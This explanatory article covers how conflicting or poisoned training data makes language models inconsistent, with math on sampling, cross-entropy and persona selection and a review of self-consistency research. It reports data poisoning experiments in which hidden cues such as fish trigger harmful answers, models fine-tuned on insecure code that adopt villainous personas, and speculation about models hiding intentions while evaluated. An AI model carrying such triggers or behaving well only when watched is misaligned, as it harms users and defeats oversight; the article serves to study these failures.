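# How conflicting or degraded training data makes language models inconsistent, and why it matters

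## What inconsistent behaviour in a language model looks like

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text will continue. A model behaves inconsistently when it gives conflicting answers to the same question, or shows one character in one setting and a different character in another. Its training data can cause this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards the model gave no harmful answers to ordinary prompts, including one from a user who felt bored on a road trip, and it scored as well as before on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthful answering. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were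 harmful. Someone who saw both kinds of answer without knowing about the recipes might well conclude that the model was broken or answered at random.

### From predicting text to playing a character

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, an introduction for general readers, uses the example "The cat sat on the", which a model will probably continue with "mat". Strictly, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and "mat" comes high on the list. The program around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random drawing is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the likeliest token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the usual formula for its probability at temperature T is

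p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split widens to about 69 and 31, at 2 it narrows to 55 and 45, and as the temperature approaches zero the model answers "yes" every time. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that higher temperatures bring more variety but also more risk of error. At a temperature of 1, two people who put this question to the same, unchanged model will get opposite answers 48% of the time.

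The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. (Continued pretraining resumes this process later on new text.) The resulting base model has no default character and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given, which makes it awkward to use. Understanding AI gives the example of asking a base model "What's the capital of France?" The model might respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because its training text includes lists of such questions.

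Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of example answers. It is one part of post-training, which is everything after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI showed how this could work in early 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. The company first trained the model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to push the model towards the answers the contractors preferred.

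Post-training aims to produce a persona, the stable character (traits, values, manner) that a model's answers express in a given context. A chat model's default persona is the Assistant, which is helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out one of them and refines it. On this account, the other characters remain in the model after post-training.

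In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference between the roles was how closely each resembled the Assistant, the models' default persona. Coding questions and practical how-to requests kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. A model could therefore behave quite inconsistently even without corrupted training data.

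### Four things people mean by "incoherent"

The most obvious case is garbled text within one answer. For example, a model asked how to boil an egg might write, "Lower the egg into the Tuesday of the water, and the shell, the shell, the parliament." A reader can see the problem without comparing the answer with another. Researchers usually catch this with a coherence score, a rating from 0 to 100 that another model gives to a single answer. Experiments can also cause garbling as a side effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers directly altered a model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour. At the strengths that brought it out, the answers sometimes made no sense or broke off.

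A model can also write well-formed sentences that contradict each other. For example, a user might ask ten times what year the town bridge opened and get 1911 six times and 1924 four times. Each answer on its own would earn a high coherence score. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* distinguishes wrong answers that vary when the input stays the same, because of irrelevant factors such as the random seed, from wrong answers that are identical every time. Repeating the question exposes the first kind but not the second, since a model that always answers 1924 is consistent but may still be wrong.

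A model's character can also change between contexts. For example, a model might tell a customer who asks about a loan to compare interest rates, but tell another who asks for the same advice in a table to forge a payslip. Real cases are less clear-cut. On 8 July 2025 the Grok bot on the social network X, which runs on a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to post antisemitic comments. Understanding AI quotes an observer who saw it praise Hitler when users baited it and then call him a genocidal monster when they followed up. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way. xAI blamed an unauthorised update that had added instructions to the bot's context, including one not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Understanding AI plausibly suggests that the bot's access to live posts on X also contributed, since its own worst remarks were drawing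 the most attention there and the website's chatbot lacked that feed. Nobody tested these explanations experimentally, so we can only guess how much each factor contributed.

In the fourth sense, what a model writes about itself doesn't match what it does. For example, a model might say it would never leave a security hole in a customer's code, then write a login page that any visitor can break into. Clear real examples are hard to find. A researcher told Understanding AI that developers train some assistants to deny having preferences, even though the models do seem to have implicit ones, and that this creates a tension in their character. But a model's description of itself can also change along with its behaviour. When OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code, the model's written reasoning occasionally described its role as a "bad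 boy persona", which fairly described its behaviour.

Self-consistency covers a model's agreement with itself across repeated samples, rewordings and contexts, and between what it says and what it does. Consistency on one of these comparisons guarantees little about the others. For example, the model with the poisoned recipes wrote readable English and kept its test score, and a tester who repeated the road-trip question a hundred times would have found no harmful answers.

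### The trouble with "schizophrenic"

Observers sometimes call such a model "schizophrenic", which mistakes schizophrenia for a split personality. People with the condition "do not have a split personality", according to the *Overview* of schizophrenia from the NHS, Britain's public health service, which lists symptoms including hallucinations, delusions and muddled thoughts. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler made the word from Greek roots for splitting and for the mind, to describe a disintegration of functions such as thinking and feeling. A couple of decades later, the media were using it for anything contradictory and for "split personality", according to *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia*. When the charity Rethink Mental Illness surveyed 1,500 people, half still believed that schizophrenia meant having a split personality, as the BBC's *Have you got the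 wrong impression about schizophrenia?* reported. In an Austrian survey, medical doctors misunderstood the term more often than any other group.

Calling an inconsistent language model "schizophrenic" adds to the difficulties of people with schizophrenia. About 23 million people worldwide live with the condition, and the WHO fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025) calls the stigma against them "intense and widespread". *Towards a name change of schizophrenia* (Leucht, Yurtseven and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing the name, citing surveys in which patients and clinicians found it stigmatising. The National Center on Disability and Journalism in the United States tells reporters not to use "schizophrenic" to mean inconsistent or contradictory, which is how people use it when describing language models.

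Some borrowing from psychiatry is defensible. de Boer and colleagues, who work in the field, see a useful parallel between patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events and models that fill gaps in their information with invented facts. But they insist that the likeness lies in outward behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Calling a model "schizophrenic" can also get in the way of understanding it, because the word sounds like a diagnosis and people may stop looking for a cause once they have one. Unlike a psychiatrist, a developer can go through the training data, find the poisoned recipes, train a fresh copy without them and see whether the behaviour disappears.

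### Noise, damage, or a cue that nobody has tried

A handful of bad answers from a model that mostly behaves well may be random noise. If so, every prompt carries some chance of a bad answer, and sampling occasionally produces one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between its attempts. A model that dates a 1911 bridge to 1924 on every attempt scores zero. A model whose answers scatter around 1911 and average out to it scores one. Such noise can still be harmful, and the paper compares scattered failures to industrial accidents.

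Alternatively, the training may have done general damage and made the model worse at most things, which should show on tasks unrelated to the bad data. The best-known experiment in the field at first looks like an example of this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer requests for Python code with insecure code and no warning. They discovered emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about factual questions and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On the original tests, it did not arise in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that came with an educational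 purpose.

The harm spread, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%. A model can score lower on a truthfulness test because it has lost the ability to answer or because it has taken on a persona that lies, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Other evidence favours the persona explanation. The results of fine-tuning on secure code make it unlikely that the fine-tuning process itself was to blame. OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice on car maintenance, then asked the model for ten quick ways to make money. Its list started with robbing a bank and included a Ponzi scheme. The answers were fluent and relevant, but they were what a villain would say. OpenAI also found an internal pattern that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in fine-tuned models.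 Training on 120 examples of secure code returned a model that had learned from insecure code to 0% misalignment on OpenAI's test questions, and lost abilities would be unlikely to return after so little training.

The remaining explanation is that the model responds consistently to some feature of the prompt that the tester has not noticed or has never included. Dubiński and colleagues call the harmful version conditional misalignment, in which harm appears only when the prompt resembles the bad part of the training data. It is easy to mistake for noise. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts about the sea and to no others, and one in fifty test prompts mentions the sea. The overall rate is one harmful answer in a thousand, which most testers would put down to chance. A company that rents out fishing boats would see a rate close to one in twenty, because most of its customers'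 prompts would be about the sea.

Each of these possibilities calls for a different response from a developer deciding whether to release a model. If the cause is noise, enough test questions will give a fair estimate of how often users will see the problem. The developer can then judge whether that rate is tolerable, or reduce it by lowering the temperature or taking the majority answer from several samples. General damage tends to show up in ordinary tests of ability, and the sensible response is to go back to an earlier version or retrain. If the cause is a hidden cue, a clean result covers only the kinds of prompt tested. More questions of the same kind would make the developer more confident without making the model safer, so it is better to examine the training data. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but they point out that bad examples that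 slip into real training will also be mixed with a larger quantity of good ones, as the fish recipes were.

The cue explanation is easy to misuse, because anyone can blame a stray answer on a trigger that nobody has found yet. It is credible when a researcher names the cue beforehand, adds it to an otherwise matching prompt and sees the rate of bad answers change, as happened when the road trip became a fishing trip. Even then, chance played a part, since more than nine in ten answers about the fishing trip were not harmful.

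## Theory: why a model trained on conflicting data does not settle on one answer

When the training text contains two answers to one question, the best prediction of the next token splits the probability between them. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) gives an example from translation. The German phrase "Ich fange an" appears twice in the training data, once translated as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". A model that put nearly all its probability on "begin" would have a high loss on the second example, so training pushes it to divide its probability between the two words. Both translations are correct here, but training would have the same effect if one were wrong.

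### Why models copy the proportions in their data

The penalty is cross-entropy. For each training example, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave that token 90% pays 0.11, and a model that gave it 10% pays 2.30. Suppose a question appears N times in the data, with answer A in a fraction y of cases and answer B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of x, its total penalty, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) also writes out, is

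L(x) = −N·y·ln x − N·(1 − y)·ln(1 − x)

The slope of this curve is −N·y/x + N·(1 − y)/(1 − x), which equals zero only when x = y. The penalty rises on either side of that point, so a model that minimises the penalty gives A a probability equal to A's share of the data.

The result also holds for more than two answers. If p stands for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities, the average penalty splits into two parts, as *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) sets out:

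H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how mixed the data are, and no model can reduce it. The divergence D(p‖q) measures the mismatch between model and data, and it is zero only when q equals p. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for each context separately, showing that the best predictor reproduces the frequencies of whatever followed that context in the data. The same holds for whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

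Two independent samples disagree with probability 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. If 30% of the training examples date the town bridge's opening to 1924 and 70% to 1911, the disagreement rate is 1 − (0.09 + 0.49), or 42%. A 5/95 split gives 9.5%, nearly twice the minority's share, because either sample may be the one with the minority answer. These figures assume a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the 42% falls to about 26%. If the program always takes the most likely answer, a model trained on either split gives 1911 every time, and a tester sees no sign of the conflict. The calculation doesn't depend on which date is true, though experiments with contradictory facts test whether real models are more likely to give the true answer anyway.

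Sometimes the documents agree, but the model can't tell apart the cases they describe. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) analyses a model that gives the same probabilities in n equally common contexts, although each context has its own correct action. In every context, a share p of the training examples shows the same easy action instead of the correct one. Training loss is lowest when the model gives the easy action probability p and each correct action (1 − p)/n. Suppose there are 20 bridges with different opening years, and one document in ten gives "1900" as a placeholder. A model that can't tell the bridges apart gives 1900 a probability of 10% and each correct year only 4.5%. If it always outputs the most likely answer, it gives 1900 for every bridge.

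Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) shows that two models can assign the same probability to the example answers but different amounts to incorrect ones. Small errors also add up over long texts. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token completes 200 tokens without error only 13% of the time. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves a related worst-case result, that a small cross-entropy error guarantees little about long outputs. Some inconsistency therefore comes from ordinary prediction error rather than conflict in the data.

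### What a cue changes

Because the frequency result applies separately to each context, anything in the prompt that separates good examples from bad ones will matter. Take 1,000 training examples, 200 of them from a bad source. A cue, such as a mention of fish, appears in 90% of the bad examples and 1% of the good ones. That makes 180 bad examples with the cue and 8 good ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | cue) = P(cue | bad)·P(bad) / P(cue) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 96%

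Without the cue there are 20 bad examples and 792 good ones, so the probability of a bad source falls to about 2.5%.

A model that ignored the cue would give bad answers 20% of the time everywhere, and two sampled answers would be one good and one bad 32% of the time. A model that uses the cue mostly gives one kind of answer when the cue is present and the other kind when it is absent, so two samples differ in kind only about 8% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Using the cue also predicts the data much better, lowering the minimum penalty for guessing the source from 0.72 bits per example to 0.18. Training on such a mixture should therefore produce a model whose behavior depends on the cue, even when nothing goes wrong in training.

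The toy model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It assumes that every example counts equally, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. The toy model also assumes that users' prompts resemble the training prompts, so applying Bayes' rule to recipes can't predict how far the effect will extend to other prompts, such as a question about a fishing trip.

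The more closely a prompt resembles the bad training data, the worse the model's answer seems to be. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity before any bad training to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the bad data. They then trained the models on that data and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the bad training. These correlations use scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well. Still, the result suggests that a cue needn't be a particular word.

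### The persona selection model

None of this explains why poisoned recipes should affect travel advice at all. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers an explanation. Predicting a speech or a forum argument well requires some picture of the person producing it, and the characters that a model learns in this way include many possible versions of the Assistant: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training then changes the weights of these versions. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and Marks and colleagues treat it as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters likely to have given that answer gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols,

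P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | prompt, persona)

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 90% on the Assistant being a competent programmer, 9% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one. The competent programmer leaves a certain security hole in the code 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 50%. After training on one example with the hole, the weights become 28%, 56% and 16%. After three, the malicious programmer has a weight of 63% and the careless one 37%. A malicious programmer is also likely to give bad advice about money or medicine, so the harm spreads beyond code. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, and the weights would barely change. This is how the theory explains inoculation prompting, which adds such a request to the bad training examples.

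The evidence can be examples that look harmless individually. Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, described one such experiment to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The team trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, which the team had carefully left out of the training data.

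Evans also suggests why training on bad code produces a broadly bad character. An assistant who is ethical about everything except Python would be "a very weird personality", and the pretraining text contains hardly anyone like that, so a general villain is more probable from the start. But he admits that "we don't have a full explanation", since neural networks can also learn narrow, almost memorised habits.

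Conflicting examples change the characters' relative weights. Suppose a general villain starts with 100 times the weight of a character who is malicious only about fish. Poisoned fish recipes don't change that ratio, because both characters would write them. But if the villain is half as likely as the fish poisoner to write a harmless beef stew recipe, seven such recipes cut the villain's relative weight by a factor of 128, leaving the fish poisoner with more weight. On this reasoning, adding good data can favour a character who behaves well except when a cue such as fish appears, rather than restoring the original Assistant. Experiments with such cues have found much the same behaviour.

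The model's behaviour is harder to predict when nothing in the prompt separates good examples from bad. Training could leave both a decent and a malicious character plausible, so that the model adopts one of them in each conversation and mostly sticks to it. It could also favour a single erratic character who changes from one answer to the next. Repeating a question in fresh conversations wouldn't distinguish these cases, but asking several questions within one conversation might.

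Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a model contradicted itself within a single answer. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said that it was true. Their best guess is that training had produced two incompatible pictures of the Assistant, one as someone who says "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and the other as someone knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. The guess is reasonable, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every lapse can be explained as a good character badly acted.

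The theory claims only that post-training produces a distribution over personas, which the prompt then narrows. It doesn't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, point out that it doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona will be, and some of their harmful models described themselves as aligned. The theory also leaves open whether something outside the personas chooses between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model whose training rewards it for being knowledgeable but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the user still gets a false answer even though no character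 lies.

### Changing the character or damaging the cast

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that bad training also damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. On their account, the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and various kinds of misconduct merge, so a persona in the prompt has less influence on the answer. This differs from a general loss of ability, because a model could get worse at playing roles and still do well on tests of knowledge.

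A formula from *R²A* (2026), here simplified to a sum, makes the contrast clear:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z q(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

Here q is the weight of each persona z, and the second factor is how that persona answers. Reweighting changes q, whereas damage changes the second factor. (*R²A* notes that the two needn't be separate components inside the model.) Suppose someone selling a house asks whether to tell the buyer about a leak. An honest surveyor answers yes 95% of the time and a swindler 5%. If the surveyor has a weight of 90% and the swindler 10%, the model answers yes 86% of the time. Reweighting to 50% each lowers this to 50%. Damage that leaves q unchanged but makes both personas answer at random has the same effect, so by default the two models behave identically. But if a tester tells each model to play the surveyor, the reweighted one answers yes 95% of the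 time and the damaged one 50%.

The two accounts therefore make different predictions, mostly about what happens when a model plays an assigned role.

| What to measure | If training only reweights personas | If training damages the ability to keep them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers in one assigned persona (within-persona robustness) | About as stable as before | Less stable |
| Questionnaire ratings given in character | Characters keep their shades of opinion | More ratings at the ends of the scale |
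| The default Assistant's answers | Like those of a villain the original model could already play | Like those of no particular character |
| Internal activity across many personas | Shifts, but keeps its variety | Varies along fewer dimensions |

Susceptibility, the spread of average answers between personas, is a weaker test. Costa and Vicente count a rise as a sign of collapse, because personas whose answers move to the ends of a scale are further apart. But personas that become more alike, like the surveyor and the swindler above, would be closer together. Either result could therefore be taken to support the hypothesis unless its supporters say beforehand which they expect. Fine-tuning of any kind might also disrupt role-play, so each of these tests needs a control model with similar training on harmless data.

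Reweighting and collapse can both happen in the same model, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge. They propose separating the two by training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each assigned persona. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the other personas stayed distinct and stable, that would show that reweighting can occur without collapse.

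### Objections to talk of personas

One commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that the theory in the essay by Marks and colleagues could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on insecure code had left models harmless, supporters could have said that the Assistant had become a well-meaning bad programmer. Marks replied that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that lets anyone read, change or run a file. He added that the theory requires only a rise in malicious conduct compared with the original model. The worked example above shows how this could happen, since one insecure example raised the weight of the malicious programmer from 1% to 16% even though carelessness remained the more likely explanation.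 But the starting weights in that example were invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The commenter also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which is a fair request.

Marks had a better reply in another experiment. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away.

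Li and colleagues object that explaining this behavior by personas obscures the role of the data. After bad training, the harm depended on how far a prompt was from the training data, but it did not depend on distance from any training data when they told models in the prompt to be evil. Rewriting bad examples from a chat format into a code format, or the reverse, without changing their content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. These results are strong evidence against the idea that bad training switches a model completely to an evil persona. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, in which the prompt helps determine which persona appears. Still, that theory didn't predict the smooth effect of distance, whereas Li and colleagues' measure predicted it before the bad training began.

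In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual persona-related patterns inside well-behaved models, which favours the persona account. But the form of the training data also mattered. Training on related documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. A supporter of the persona account could reply that only the questions and answers show the Assistant itself behaving badly. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that models learn more from training text that looks like their later conversations.

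A different sceptical view explains broad misalignment without characters. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the accumulation account. On this account, training changes whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour. To test it, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Four unrelated domains shared much of the same pattern before any bad training. Removing the shared pattern throughout bad training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

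Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains also made the model more broadly misaligned. We would expect this under the persona account, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to have a bad character than someone who gives it on one. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, and the work covers only one model. Another result doesn't fit the account. Insecure code with an educational purpose should be weak evidence about the Assistant's character, yet it produced at least as many misaligned answers as plain insecure code.

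Nadaf's shared pattern is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that no single direction of misalignment carries over between data sets. In one of their tests, they took the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse. But Nadaf looked for the pattern before bad training, while Li and colleagues looked afterwards. A model could start with a common representation of recklessness and still change in different ways depending on the data, but neither study tested this.

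Other readers on LessWrong thought that describing models as personas exaggerates how human they are. One pointed out that no human programmer writes a whole file in one pass without getting tired, or starts each day with no memory except a set of notes. Marks and colleagues answer part of this objection by applying human psychology only to the character, not to the network that simulates it. They are less sure what will happen as reinforcement learning grows, because a model that learns more after pretraining may depend less on the characters it learned during pretraining. Their impression is that the theory predicted behaviour no less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and offer no measurements.

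## How self-consistency is measured

The simplest way to measure self-consistency is to ask a model the same question several times and count how many pairs of answers agree. If n answers fall into groups of n_1, n_2 and so on, the share of pairs that agree is

agreement = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If a model answers a question about the town bridge ten times, giving 1911 six times and 1924 four times, 21 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, or 47%. With more samples, this agreement rate approaches Σp², where p is the probability of each answer, and the disagreement rate is 1 − Σp². Small samples can miss rare answers. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time, and thirty will miss it 21% of the time.

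Short answers, such as years, are easy to compare, but longer pieces of work are not. For agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures three things across repeated runs: whether the agent succeeds each time, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. According to the paper, an agent is hard to audit if its actions vary. For example, an agent might approve the same refund on every run but check the receipt on only half of them.

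Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and added an irrelevant passage to some of the prompts. The passage made the reasoning worse but left the answers about as repeatable as before, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the damage.

*How Language Models Fail* (2026) instead looks for warning signs within a single attempt, using the model's uncertainty about each token. It distinguishes failures in which the model settles on a wrong line of reasoning early from failures in which it never settles on one. Repeating the question should easily expose the second kind, but it would expose the first only if the model settled on different wrong lines of reasoning in different attempts.

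### Splitting error into bias and variance

When the right answer is known, a researcher can work out how much of a model's error is steady and how much varies between attempts. Take a question with four options. Let y be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others, let f be the same kind of list for one of the model's answers, and let f̄ be the average of f over many answers. Then

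E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how far individual answers are from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions in a test, divided by the average squared error summed over the same questions.

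| How often the model picks A (right), B, C and D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it has a 0 where the 1 should be and a 1 where a 0 should be. The first two models are each wrong six times in ten, so each has an average error of 1.2. The first model's average answer is off by 0.6 on both A and B, which gives a squared bias of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The second model's average answer is off by 0.6 on A but by only 0.2 on each of the other three answers, which gives 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. The rest of the error is variance, which equals the disagreement rate for single choices like these.

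If a developer takes the most common of many answers, the second model will almost always be right, because it gives A twice as often as any other answer, while the first model will almost always be wrong.

The third row shows a weakness of the measure. This model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet its errors count as 90% incoherent. When all the errors fall on one option, error-incoherence equals one minus the error rate, so a model that makes the same mistake less often scores as more incoherent.

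### What the Hot Mess study found

*The Hot Mess of AI* applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for scientific reasoning and MMLU for general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result, and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and took three samples with each set.

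The main multiple-choice results use a measure based on cross-entropy, the penalty used in training, instead of squared error, but the researchers found the same pattern with both. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and compared the results with a perfect score. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how widely the answers varied in meaning and did not estimate bias.

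Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so the study doesn't show that letting a model reason for longer makes it more incoherent. Something about a particular attempt, such as an early wrong turn, may make it both longer and less predictable.

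The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. Larger models are also more accurate, which can raise the ratio without any change in what the errors are, as the third row of the table shows. Higher accuracy may explain some of the rise on hard questions, but it can't explain the fall on easy ones or the difference between long and short attempts that were about equally accurate.

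Averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA in groups of up to 32 reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged. Averaging is seldom possible when a model acts in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as sending a payment and average the results.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Based on these results, *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that when advanced AI systems fail at long, difficult tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained into them. Its blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The argument is that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal would go wrong in the same way each time, which would appear as bias, but the errors on long tasks were mostly variance.

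LessWrong user RobertM quickly criticized the prediction in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as hugely incoherent, and he asked why that should reassure anyone. One of the researchers replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary from run to run.

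That reply is only partly right. Suppose an agent steals money in one run out of ten, always by the same careful method, and does its job properly in the other nine. If we score each run as a choice between stealing and working, this is the third row of the table, and the agent's errors are 90% incoherent. But within the run where it steals, the agent's behavior is coherent. In another reply, the research team acknowledges that they didn't study whether a model's errors within a single run are related to each other, which we would need to know to assess a case like this.

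Error-incoherence can also be high when a model's answers depend predictably on the prompt, so a high score alone doesn't show that the behaviour is random. For example, a model might always give the right answer after five of the ten sets of worked examples and always pick the wrong answer B after the other five. Pooling the samples would give an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though the model's answer never varies for a given set of examples. There is no evidence that this happened in the study, and a researcher could check by calculating the variance separately for each set.

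RobertM also argued that a model that hides its intentions would appear friendly while anyone was measuring it. The researcher answered that such a model's behavior would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want. But a test would detect this bias only if it included situations in which the model misbehaves. For example, a test that asked only about road trips would have found no harmful bias in the model with the poisoned recipes.

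In one experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM replied that the smallest models failed because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different objective, so the result provides almost no evidence about misaligned goals.

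*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The correlation between length and variation would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how models fail in general.

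The research team accepted some of the criticism and revised the blog post. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", but the ICLR abstract still uses "incoherence".

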